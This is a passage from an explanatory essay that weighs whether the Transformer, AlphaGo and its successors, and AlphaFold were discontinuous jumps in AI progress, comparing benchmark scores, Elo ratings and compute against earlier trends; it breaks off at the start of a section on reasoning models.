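| Mixture-of-experts | 26.0 | 40.6 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Transformer, small | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

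The German result is the most impressive. The small Transformer beat every earlier system, including the best ensemble, which used 23 times as much compute. The large Transformer scored 1.1 points higher than the small one, using about as much compute as the best earlier single model.

The improvement on French was smaller. The small Transformer did worse than every other system in the table. The large one beat the best earlier single model by 1.2 points with about a fifth of the compute, but beat the best ensemble by only 0.5 points. That last comparison is uncertain because the paper's abstract and table give the large model's score as 41.8, while its main text gives 41.0. *An In-depth Walkthrough on Evolution of Neural Machine Translation* (2020) repeats roughly the lower figure. If 41.0 is right, the best ensembles were still slightly ahead.

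That survey also describes the Transformer as using 10 to 100 times less compute than the best earlier models. This is about right for some of the ensembles, but the largest reduction compared with a single model with published compute was about 7-fold.

In the year or so between GNMT and the Transformer, other methods raised the best single-model score by 1.4 points in German and 0.6 in French. The Transformer then added 2.4 and 1.2 points, no more than twice the earlier gain in either language. As with AlexNet, the baseline is far too short for a precise figure, but it gives no sign of a jump equal to ten years of progress.

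### Almost two years, or 60-fold?

Later estimates of the Transformer's value seem to differ, even when drawn from the same paper. Summarising a paper by Ho and colleagues, MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL) said the Transformer was worth "almost two years" of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues write that the same paper attributes a 60-fold gain to the move from LSTMs to Transformers.

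The first version of the paper supports MIT's account. In it, Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer brought a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Their data included 103 Transformers and 127 other networks. They added a term to their scaling law that lets Transformers have a lower loss than other networks of the same size trained on the same amount of data. The fit put the loss 4.6% lower, which corresponds to the 7.2-fold gain.

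To convert the sevenfold gain into years, they compared it with the 22,000-fold total gain over nine years. On a logarithmic scale, it is about 20% of that total, or about 1.8 years of progress at the average rate.

The 60-fold figure probably comes from the 61-fold reduction that Hernandez and Brown found for machine translation, which the same paper quotes as an example. They compared a 2017 Transformer with a 2014 system, so the reduction includes the effects of attention and everything else invented in between, not just the Transformer. Hernandez and Brown also compared the Transformer with GNMT, which was only a year older, and found a 9-fold reduction.

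Gundlach and colleagues also estimate the gain without relying on this citation. Extrapolating from their own experiments, they put it at about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, and they cite another study that puts it at 20- to 50-fold for training runs of around 10^19 operations. Their figure is higher than Ho and colleagues' mainly because they let the Transformer's advantage grow with compute, while the earlier formula applied the same percentage reduction in loss at every scale. They also compare a modern Transformer with a plain LSTM. The translation systems of 2017 were considerably better than a plain LSTM, so the improvement people saw that year was smaller.

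All these figures can be put on one scale by using Ho and colleagues' average pace, at which the compute needed halves every 8.4 months:

| Estimate | Comparison | Gain | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaswani and colleagues | Best earlier single model, French | More than 5 | More than 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | Other networks in general | 7.2 (3.3–45.7) | 2.0 (1.2–3.9) |
| Hernandez and Brown | GNMT, one year older | 9 | 2.2 |
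| Hernandez and Brown | 2014 system, three years older | 61 | 4.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Plain LSTM, at 2017 compute | 77 | 4.4 |

If we subtract the years that had passed, the 9-fold and 61-fold gains each put translation only about 1.2 years ahead of trend. This conversion is rough, because the 8.4-month pace comes from language modelling rather than translation and already includes the Transformer's own contribution. But a rough conversion is enough here, because all these gains are far too small for a ten-year jump.

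Counting operations may undervalue the Transformer, because spreading the work over many chips shortens training without reducing the number of operations. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the Transformer may have made it easier to use large amounts of compute, in which case their estimate would be too low.

### From translation to GPT-3

In 2017, there was little evidence that the Transformer would change much beyond translation. Vaswani and colleagues tried it on one other task, working out the grammatical structure of English sentences, and it did well.

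In 2018, OpenAI built the first GPT by training a Transformer to predict the next word in a large collection of books, then adapting it to other tasks with a little extra training. A few months later, Google's BERT learned from general text by filling in missing words. On GLUE, a new set of nine tests of language understanding, BERT scored 80.5, which was 7.7 points above the previous best.

Hernandez and Brown note that GLUE became too easy after only nine months, while programs took seven years to reach human level on ImageNet and 15 years on MNIST, an older test of handwritten digits. This is probably the best evidence that the Transformer brought sudden progress on a fairly broad measure. But GLUE was introduced in 2018, so there was almost no earlier trend to break. BERT also combined the new design with pre-training on much more text, and its score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

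GPT-3 followed in 2020, three years after the original paper. It could attempt many tasks after seeing a few examples in its instructions, with no further training. It had 175 billion parameters. Training it took about 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly 13,000 times as many as training the large translation model of 2017.

Most of the improvement after 2018 seems to have come from that growth. Using their fitted formula, Ho and colleagues attribute about 93% of the improvement in text prediction between an early Transformer language model from 2018 and GPT-3 to larger models and more data, and about 7% to better methods. Even between an LSTM from 2016 and that 2018 Transformer, they attribute 79% of the improvement to the larger model.

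These percentages probably understate the Transformer's contribution. If its advantage grows with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest, some of the gain that the formula attributes to scale was available only to Transformers.

The Transformer's design appeared all at once, though the attention mechanism it used was already three years old. Translation scores rose faster than usual in 2017, putting them perhaps a year or two ahead of the trend. Broader language ability improved over the following three years, as developers added pre-training and far more compute. A government watching translation benchmarks in 2017 would have had little reason to expect GPT-3. But it could have noticed GPT and BERT before GPT-3 arrived in 2020.

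## Did game-playing programs improve in jumps?

Unlike image recognition and translation, chess and Go have decades of results from before neural networks took over. These results provide a much better baseline for judging whether a new method broke the trend.

### Chess

Players of both games measure strength with Elo ratings, which depend only on who beats whom. If one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player's average score per game (1 for a win, half for a draw) should be

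expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. The expected score depends only on the difference between two ratings, so ratings from different lists aren't directly comparable.

The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates chess programs by playing them against each other on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked at the top program's rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress. Progress was very regular except for a jump of about four years in 2008. IBM's Deep Blue won its famous match against world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, during this period of steady progress.

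Hardware probably explains some of the regularity. A traditional chess program searches through possible moves and replies, then scores the resulting positions with a formula. Grace cites an estimate that a program needs about six times the speed to look one move further ahead. In experiments from the 1970s, each extra move added about 200 rating points, though the gain was smaller for stronger programs. Chips got faster at a steady rate, so ratings rose steadily too. The best programs gained about 50 points a year for four decades, and Grace roughly estimates that half of this gain came from hardware.

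The 2008 jump had two causes. The Swedish association moved some programs to much faster computers, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points. At 50 points a year, that accounts for about 2.4 of the jump's four years of progress. A new program, Deep Rybka 3, also took the lead. It must have contributed to the jump, because two other rating lists jumped at around the same time without changing their hardware.

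Chess programs adopted neural networks late. Giraffe, an early neural-network program from 2015, was only about as strong as ordinary programs of the late 1990s. In December 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading traditional program, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. That score corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points, or two years of progress at the usual pace, but the two programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so the figure is uncertain. In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network, which raised the program's rating by very roughly another 100 points.

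Chess programs are still improving in small steps. On the list that Stefan Pohl Computer Chess published in November 2026, the latest test version of Stockfish was 4 points above the version from a week earlier and 15 points above the last full release.

### Go before AlphaGo

Go was much harder for computers than chess. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves and a typical Go position about 250, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Nobody had a good formula for scoring Go positions either. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the first Go program to 1968 and superhuman play to 2017. Programs had passed the level of human beginners by 1987, so they took at least 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level.

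Go players have ranks as well as ratings. Amateurs move up through the kyu grades, from about 30 kyu to 1 kyu, and then through the dan grades, from 1 dan upwards. One grade is worth about one handicap stone, roughly a free move for the weaker player at the start.

Go programs improved unevenly over the three decades before 2013, by about one stone a year on average, according to Grace. In a yearly challenge against strong young players, the handicap the best program needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but didn't fall at all during one three-year stretch. Faster processors hardly helped from about 2000 to 2006, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Go programs couldn't make good use of the extra speed, whereas chess programs could use it to search deeper.

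In 2006, Monte Carlo tree search gave programs a way to judge positions without a scoring formula. From a given position, the program plays many quick, partly random games to the end, called rollouts, and counts how often each side wins. It also builds a tree of possible moves and spends more rollouts on the moves that have done well so far. More computing gives better estimates. Doubling the computing added about 100 Elo points, though the gain shrank as programs got stronger.

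GnuGo, which used the best search methods from before 2006, had a rank of 5 kyu on a popular Go server. By 2015, the strongest Monte Carlo programs, running on better hardware, had reached 6 dan. That is ten grades higher, or about one grade a year. One new idea, Monte Carlo search, had ended a period of slow progress, but most of its benefits came gradually, as programmers refined it and gave it more computing power.

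Progress then seems to have slowed again. A program called Zen reached 5 dan in 2011, according to *Computer Go*. In 2012 and 2013, the best programs beat top professionals only with a four-stone handicap. In 2014, a strong amateur won a five-game match against Crazy Stone, another leading program, with no handicap.

Late in 2014, programmers began training convolutional networks to predict the moves of expert Go players. One such network, from a group that included future members of the AlphaGo team, won 11% of its games against a good Monte Carlo program without looking ahead. This method was public about a year before AlphaGo's first match.

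### How AlphaGo worked

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described DeepMind's AlphaGo in January 2016. AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with two kinds of neural network.

The first, a policy network, suggests promising moves. The researchers trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs, and it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best published result from any other group. They then improved a copy of the network by having it play against earlier versions of itself. Without any search, the improved copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, which the 2014 network had beaten 11% of the time.

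The second, a value network, estimates who will win from a given position. When the researchers trained it on complete human games, it mostly memorised the results, because successive positions in one game are nearly identical and share the same winner. They fixed this by having the improved policy network play itself 30 million times and training the value network on one position from each game.

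During a game, AlphaGo repeatedly follows a path through its tree of possible moves. At each position, it picks the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P ÷ (1 + N)

Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the policy network gives it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose the policy network gives one move a probability of 40% and another 10%. At first, the bonus u is four times as large for the 40% move. After the search has tried that move nine times, its bonus has fallen to a tenth of its original size, so the search will switch to the 10% move unless the 40% move's results are clearly better.

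AlphaGo scores the position at the end of each path with both the value network and one quick rollout, then averages the two scores. When its time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games. It used 1,202 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 176 graphics chips (GPUs). Silver and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs with about five seconds per move:

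| Program | Elo rating | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| GnuGo | 431 | 1 CPU |
| Fuego | 1,148 | 16 CPUs |
| Pachi | 1,298 | 16 CPUs |
| Zen | 1,888 | 8 CPUs |
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 | 32 CPUs |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 2,890 | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs |
| AlphaGo, distributed | 3,140 | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs |

On one machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against the other programs.

### Hardware or method?

The distributed version of AlphaGo was rated 1,211 Elo points above Crazy Stone. Running on many machines instead of one added only 250 of those points, about a fifth, though it took more than 20 times as much hardware.

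The other 961 points are harder to divide, because the single machine was also better than Crazy Stone's. The tests in which Silver and colleagues removed parts of AlphaGo help here. All these versions had the same machine available and used tree search:

| Parts used | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Rollouts only | 1,457 |
| Value network only | 1,655 |
| Value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| Policy and value networks | 2,177 |
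| Policy network and rollouts | 2,416 |
| All three | 2,890 |

AlphaGo was much weaker than Crazy Stone when it ran without its policy and value networks, even though it used 48 CPUs and Crazy Stone used 32. The extra CPUs therefore explain little or none of the full version's lead over Crazy Stone.

GPUs mattered more, because the neural networks ran on them. In a separate test, going from eight GPUs to two lowered AlphaGo's rating by 152 points, and going from eight to one lowered it by 709. So two GPUs, which a hobbyist could have bought, would have preserved most of the lead. But GPUs would not have helped Crazy Stone, which had no neural networks to run on them. Much of the gain came from combining neural networks with GPUs, so there is no single correct way to divide it between hardware and method.

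Training also used 50 GPUs for about a month in total, which would have been expensive for the individuals and small university groups that wrote most other Go programs.

The same tests show how much of the method was new. With the policy network and rollouts but no value network, AlphaGo was 487 points ahead of Crazy Stone. Adding the value network brought another 474. So about half of the single-machine lead came from predicting good moves, which other programmers were already trying, although AlphaGo's network did it unusually well. The other half came from the value network, which was the more original part. (The value network looks somewhat more important if it is added before the policy network, when it brings 620 points.)

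### A decade ahead of trend, or a few years?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later debated the speed of AI progress with fellow researcher Paul Christiano, was alarmed by the result. He described it as at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go and took it as evidence that new algorithms can produce sudden gains in competence. The methods that worked in chess had not worked as well in Go, which human experts play largely by intuition. He worried most that if neural networks could learn that kind of skill, they might be able to learn many others.

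Silver and colleagues, however, wrote only that people had believed a win over a professional was at least a decade away. That describes what people expected, and even expectations varied. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had expected it to take about ten more years. Early in 2015, Michael Bowling, an expert on game-playing AI, predicted superhuman Go within five years. In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend and predicted superhuman play in about four years, which was slightly too early.

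The ratings also suggest a smaller jump. At 230 points per amateur dan, the conversion that Silver and colleagues use, AlphaGo was 4.2 dan ahead of Crazy Stone when it ran on one machine and 5.3 dan ahead when it ran on many. Programs had improved by about one stone, or one dan, a year over the long run, so this lead amounts to four or five years of progress. Handicap games give roughly the same result. Crazy Stone lost 77% of its games against the single-machine version even when it started with four extra stones.

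A shorter baseline gives a very different result. If the best programs improved only from 5 dan to 6 dan between 2011 and 2015, AlphaGo's lead of 4.2 dan equals about 17 years of progress at that rate. Ranks come in whole steps, so the true improvement could have been anything from almost zero to almost two dan. Even if it was almost two dan, AlphaGo would have been more than eight years ahead.

Yudkowsky's figure is defensible only if the slowdown was the real trend. The long-run pace is based on far more data, and the slowdown was already ending. In late 2015, a Facebook program that combined a neural network with search improved by two or three dan in a few months. An experimental version of Zen, reportedly also with a neural network, briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. These programs were not in the AlphaGo tournament, so AlphaGo's lead over the newest programs was probably smaller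 than the ratings in the table suggest.

Miles Brundage, who studies AI policy, argued in 2016 that AlphaGo should be compared with a trend adjusted for hardware, data and effort. One or two people using ordinary computers had written most earlier programs, while DeepMind had a team of 15 to 20 people and far more hardware. He thought AlphaGo might be a few years ahead of the reported trend, but that it was unclear whether it was ahead of an adjusted one. He pointed out that changing the hardware alone moved AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000.

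Brundage seems closer to the truth about the size of the jump, though his point about hardware is weaker than it looks. More than half of that range came from adding a second GPU, and the huge cluster made much less difference. Effort is harder to adjust for, because nobody knows how strong Crazy Stone would have become with a team of 20 and a month on 50 GPUs.

Adjusting for effort is reasonable for measuring how good an idea was, but less helpful for anticipating the next jump. Anyone following the public ratings would have been surprised by AlphaGo, and a rich company entering a field of hobbyists is one of the more likely causes of such surprises.

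### AlphaGo's successors

DeepMind's next versions improved much faster than Go programs had before. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave these ratings:

| Version | Known for | Elo rating | Hardware used to play |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beating Fan Hui, October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beating Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
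| AlphaGo Master | Winning 60 games against top players, January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero | Learning without human games, October 2017 | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |

(TPUs are Google's own AI chips. Lee Sedol had won 18 international titles.)

These gaps look larger in Elo points than in handicap stones. According to Okun's report from a conference in China, David Silver, who led the project, said in May 2017 that AlphaGo Fan could give the earlier programs a four-stone handicap, Lee could give Fan three stones, and Master could give Lee three. At 230 points per stone, the Elo gap between Lee and Master would equal almost five stones. Silver also warned that a handicap stone may not mean the same thing between programs as it does between people.

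If his figures are right, the best program in January 2017 was ten stones stronger than the older programs of 2015. At the old pace, that gain would have taken ten years. It took little more than one, which put Go programs almost nine years ahead of trend. No single version was ten years ahead of the long-run trend, but their combined gains came close. Progress in Go therefore looks like a moderate jump followed by much faster improvement, at least while DeepMind kept working on it.

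AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and learned only by playing itself. It used one network to produce both its move probabilities, p, and its prediction of the winner, v. Searching ahead gives better move probabilities, π, than the network does on its own. After each batch of games, training adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π·log p

where z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. (The full formula also has a small penalty for large parameters.) The first part is large when the network misjudges the winner, and the second when its probabilities differ from the results of the search. A better network then makes the next search stronger, and so on.

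AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training and beat it 100–0 after 72 hours. This was not a discontinuity, because the program's strength rose smoothly throughout a single training run of about three days. People following the field cared about how far the finished program was ahead of Master, the previous best.

Zero's lead over Master was only 327 Elo points. Master used the same algorithm and network design as Zero, but also learned from human games. Doing without human knowledge was the paper's most striking idea, but it apparently added much less strength than the changes Master already had. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 points, and so did adopting the residual design that had won the ImageNet contest in 2015.

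Later versions of AlphaGo needed less hardware to play, but training them took a lot of compute. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet.

AlphaZero followed in December 2017. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) points out that the best chess programs were so specialised that adapting them to another game took a lot of human work. AlphaZero used one algorithm for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), training separately for each. According to *AlphaGo Zero*, it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40 and also beat leading chess and shogi programs. Playing strength improved modestly in both Go and chess. The larger change was that one method could master several games, which supports Yudkowsky's view that the approach was fairly general. However, all three are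 board games with fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play itself at them millions of times.

Other developers soon reproduced the results, and later did so with much less computing. Facebook's open version, ELF OpenGo, trained on thousands of GPUs for about two weeks. In 2019, David Wu's open program KataGo surpassed it after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, using about 50 times less computing. Wu tested six groups of changes by removing them one at a time. No group reduced the computing needed by even a factor of two, and multiplying their separate effects gives only about a ninefold reduction.

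## Did AlphaFold predict protein structures in one leap?

Two years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, DeepMind entered a biology contest. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a three-dimensional shape that affects what it does in the body. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. By 2021, biologists had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*).

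DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Progress didn't come in one leap. The best results on hard proteins improved sharply in 2016 without AlphaFold, again in 2018 with the first AlphaFold, and most of all in 2020 with AlphaFold 2.

### A blind test every two years

CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) is a contest to predict protein structures that experimenters have solved, or are about to solve, but haven't made public. Research groups receive the proteins' sequences and usually have three weeks to submit predictions, which independent assessors compare with the experimental structures. Nobody can train a program on the answers, which is a better safeguard than most AI benchmarks have.

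The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and look at one carbon atom in each amino acid. They work out what percentage of these atoms are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of the right place, then average the four percentages:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

If the percentages are 40, 60, 80 and 100, the GDT is 70. A random structure scores 20 to 30, and a score above about 50 usually means the overall shape is right, according to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*. Above about 90, a prediction is roughly as accurate as an experiment.

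Targets are easier if a related protein has a known structure to copy from. The hardest ones have no detectable relative of this kind.

### Which parts touch?

Much of the early progress on hard targets came from working out which amino acids touch in the folded protein. Biologists can infer this by comparing the protein with related proteins from many species. Amino acids that touch tend to change together, because a mutation in one often requires a matching mutation in the other.

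Positions can also change together without touching. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C may seem linked. For years, only about 20% of programs' most confident contact predictions were correct. In 2016, statistical methods that considered all the pairs at once got much better at separating direct links from indirect ones. In 2018, convolutional networks brought another large gain by treating the table of possible contacts like an image. Such networks didn't arrive suddenly, since *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2019) dates the first use of deep learning for this task to the 2012 contest.

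| Contest | Most confident contacts that were correct | Best score on hard targets (GDT) |
|---|---|---|
| CASP10 (2012) | About 20% | About 20 |
| CASP11 (2014) | 27% | Slightly higher |
| CASP12 (2016) | 47% | About 40 |
| CASP13 (2018) | 74% | 62 |
| CASP14 (2020) | 75% | 84.6 |

The contact figures come from Kryshtafovych and colleagues and from a review, *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*. The last two GDT scores come from *Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets in the 14th round* by Kinch, Pei and colleagues (2021), who assessed the hard targets.

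The earlier GDT scores are much rougher. The figure of 40 comes from a personal blog post, *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (automatic-ally, 2018), which puts the first AlphaFold at about 58. The table's 62 is higher because it uses the best predictions from any group. The 2012 figure is inferred from the trend described below.

### The first AlphaFold

Earlier programs mostly predicted whether two amino acids touched. The first AlphaFold's network estimated the probability of each possible distance between them. The program then gradually adjusted the whole chain until it fitted those probabilities as well as possible. A few weeks before the 2018 results came out, Jinbo Xu published a similar network, but his method used only the most likely distance for each pair.

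In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who also competed that year, described AlphaFold's advance as "two CASPs in one (really ~1.8x)", compared with the average improvement in GDT from 2012 to 2016. He warned against relying much on such a short trend and noted that target difficulty varies between contests. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that the hard targets of 2016 and 2018 were about equally difficult, so easier proteins probably don't explain the gain.

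The runner-up, Yang Zhang's group, improved by almost exactly the usual amount for one contest. Its program still used contacts but folded the chain in a more sophisticated way. AlQuraishi thought that Xu's network and Zhang's folding method together might have rivalled AlphaFold. But the groups were competing and kept their work largely secret until the contest.

That secrecy makes progress look more sudden. Up to two years of small improvements can become public in the same week.

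### AlphaFold 2's lead

AlphaFold 2, a completely redesigned system, averaged 84.6 on the 38 hard targets in 2020, while the best predictions from all the other groups averaged 66.5. Kinch and colleagues report that it beat every other group on all but two of those targets. On a slightly different set that included easier proteins, its median error in backbone position was 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

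In the 2020 contest, about two-thirds of the best predictions were roughly as accurate as experiments, according to the organisers' overview, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021). Some of the remaining disagreement may have been due to experimental error, since for one protein the best predictions fitted the raw experimental data better than the experimental structure did.

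AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) gives a sense of how surprising this was. In 2018, he expected most proteins to pass a GDT of 90 only in the late 2020s. AlphaFold 2's median score across all targets, easy and hard, was 92.4.

### How many contests' worth of progress?

The first AlphaFold gained about 18 points, 1.8 times the recent average, so the average gain must have been about 10 points per contest. The best score in 2016 was 40, so the best score in 2012, two contests earlier, would have been about 20. That is no better than a random structure, so the true figure was probably a little higher.

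AlphaFold 2 improved the score from 62 to 84.6, which would have taken 2.3 contests at the trend rate of 10 points per contest. It took only one, so AlphaFold 2 was 1.3 contests, or about 2.5 years, ahead of trend.

As with ImageNet error rates, the raw scale may understate the achievement. Even a perfect score of 100 in 2020 would have been less than six years ahead. An alternative measure is the logarithm of the shortfall (100 minus GDT). AlphaFold 2 cut the shortfall from 38 to 15.4.

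| Advance | Trend used | Contests' worth, raw GDT | Years ahead, raw GDT | Contests' worth, log of shortfall | Years ahead, log of shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AlphaFold | 2012–2016 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| AlphaFold 2 | 2012–2016 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 10.6 |
| AlphaFold 2 | 2012–2018 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.3 |

AlphaFold 2 barely passes the ten-year mark in one of these calculations and falls well short in the others. The trend to 2018 better indicates how surprised someone following the contest should have been, but it includes the first AlphaFold, so the trend to 2016 is the one that shows how much DeepMind added to the field's earlier pace.

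A longer baseline makes both jumps look bigger. AlQuraishi describes the ten years before 2012 as almost flat. Spreading the 20-point gain by 2016 over all the contests since 2002 puts the first AlphaFold about 11 years ahead on raw GDT and AlphaFold 2 about 14. But this baseline treats stagnation as the normal pace, even though the stagnation had clearly ended by 2016.

The early scores are so rough that the safest description of AlphaFold 2 is probably that it was several years ahead of trend. Its usefulness may have jumped more than its score. A prediction with the right overall shape can suggest what a protein does, but one that is nearly as accurate as an experiment can replace or speed up some laboratory work. Experimenters used predictions from the 2020 contest to help solve three of its difficult target structures.

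### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 starts with the protein's sequence, related sequences and, if available, a few known structures of related proteins. It keeps two tables, one with a row for each related sequence and the other with an entry for each pair of amino acids in the protein.

The first part of the network, called the Evoformer, updates both tables 48 times. It uses the related sequences to revise its estimates for pairs, and uses those estimates to revise how it represents the sequences. Much of this processing uses attention, the mechanism behind the Transformer. Earlier methods usually gave the network only a summary of the related sequences.

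The Evoformer also processes pairs in triangles. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 apart. The network's design lets information about two sides of a triangle easily affect the third, but it doesn't enforce this rule.

The second part, the structure module, turns the tables into a three-dimensional shape. It starts with all the amino acids at the same point, then repeatedly moves and rotates them into place. The first AlphaFold folded proteins with a separate procedure that training couldn't improve. In AlphaFold 2, training adjusts the whole network to make the final shape more accurate.

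Two further techniques helped. In recycling, the network takes its own prediction as an input to refine it, up to three more times. In self-distillation, the researchers used a trained network to predict about 350,000 unknown structures, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on both these and known structures.

### Was there one key idea?

Jumper and colleagues also trained versions of AlphaFold 2 with parts missing. They concluded that many mechanisms contributed to its accuracy. AlphaFold 2 had two kinds of triangle update, and a network with either kind alone was still highly accurate, though using both was more accurate.

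AlQuraishi's *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021) discusses the other ablations. The structure module has a special form of attention that works with positions in space, and many people had expected it to be crucial. AlQuraishi was shocked that removing it made almost no difference. Removing both this attention and recycling lowered accuracy considerably. He thought removing recycling alone did little harm, but a reader saw a large drop in the same graph. Jumper and colleagues write that recycling "contributes markedly to accuracy", which fits the reader's interpretation better.

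During training, the researchers also hid some amino acids in the related sequences and had the network fill them in, much as BERT learned from text with missing words. This exercise mattered mainly for proteins with few known relatives, for which accuracy fell substantially without it.

The clearest figures are for the databases of related sequences. Jumper and colleagues repeated the 2020 predictions without two large collections, BFD and MGnify, which include genetic material gathered from the environment:

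| Databases removed | Average loss in GDT |
|---|---|
| BFD | 0.4 |
| MGnify | 0.7 |
| Both | 6.1 |

Removing both databases lost more than five times the roughly 1.1 points expected from testing them one at a time, because either could largely make up for the absence of the other. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. Parts of the network could also make up for one another, so a small loss from removing one part doesn't prove that the part was unimportant. Ablations of the Transformer had the opposite problem, since its separate gains multiplied to more than the combined gain.

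AlQuraishi compares AlphaFold 2 to six or seven solid machine-learning papers combined in one system. It contained many ideas, and no single one seems to explain most of the gain, though researchers outside DeepMind saw the result as a single advance.

### People, computing and data

DeepMind had about ten researchers on the project in 2018, and the 2021 paper has 34 authors, which is large for an academic group. But Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the other participants in 2020 probably had far more people and computing power in total, though these were divided among competing teams.

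The main stages of training took 128 of Google's TPU cores about 11 days. The whole project took more computing, because the researchers trained five final networks and presumably many experimental ones. This was a lot for a university group, though AlQuraishi thinks good software engineering mattered more than computing power. For the 2020 contest, DeepMind ran the network in a way that took eight times as much computing per prediction, but later found that this made little or no difference to accuracy.

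Public data were essential to AlphaFold. The real structures used to train AlphaFold 2 came from the Protein Data Bank, which contains decades of work by experimenters around the world. All of them were public by April 2018, before that year's contest, so new training structures can't explain the improvement between the two AlphaFolds. AlphaFold 2 could, however, use newer structures and sequences when making predictions.

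AlQuraishi first guessed that the field would have taken ten years to get the same result without DeepMind, while a friend of his guessed two. After reading the paper, AlQuraishi settled on at least five or six years.

### Other groups catch up

Competitors had overtaken the first AlphaFold by 2020, even though DeepMind released no code for it and took many months to publish the full method. AlphaFold 2 had a bigger lead, but others caught up sooner. DeepMind published its method and code in July 2021, less than eight months after announcing the results. By then, David Baker's group had released a description of its own system, RoseTTAFold. Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe RoseTTAFold's reported accuracy as similar to AlphaFold 2's.

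Baker's group built RoseTTAFold after hearing DeepMind outline its approach at the 2020 conference. RoseTTAFold is therefore evidence of how quickly others can copy a breakthrough, and much weaker evidence that they were about to make it themselves. OpenFold's developers later rebuilt AlphaFold 2 as open software and matched its accuracy. OpenFold also performed surprisingly well when they limited its training data.

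### After 2020

Accuracy on single proteins has barely improved since 2020. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, an overview of the 2024 contest, reports a small gain from 2020 to 2022 and almost none from 2022 to 2024, despite the release of AlphaFold 3. This is probably weak evidence that the methods have stopped improving, because many predictions were already about as close to the experimental structures as they could get.

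The leap in 2020 didn't extend to every part of the contest. Progress was small on complexes, in which several proteins fit together, though the organisers expected the new methods to help there soon. In another task, which was to improve rough structures predicted by others, only four methods made the structures better on average, and none improved much more than half of the structures.

AlphaFold 2 was also substantially less accurate on single proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives. It predicts a protein's final shape but not how the protein folds into it, which AlQuraishi considers a separate problem that could take five to a hundred years to solve. He also expected little immediate effect on drug development, because most of the cost comes in later stages that better structures don't make much cheaper.

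## How large a jump were reasoning models?

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a language model that did far better on hard mathematics and science questions than GPT-4o, the company's earlier model. GPT-4o would probably have needed roughly ten times as much pre-training compute to match it, but this estimate is very uncertain. Users could ask o1 about almost anything, so a jump in a system like this is closer to what people worry about than a jump in AlphaGo, which played one game, or AlphaFold, which predicted one kind of structure.

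### Learning to think for longer

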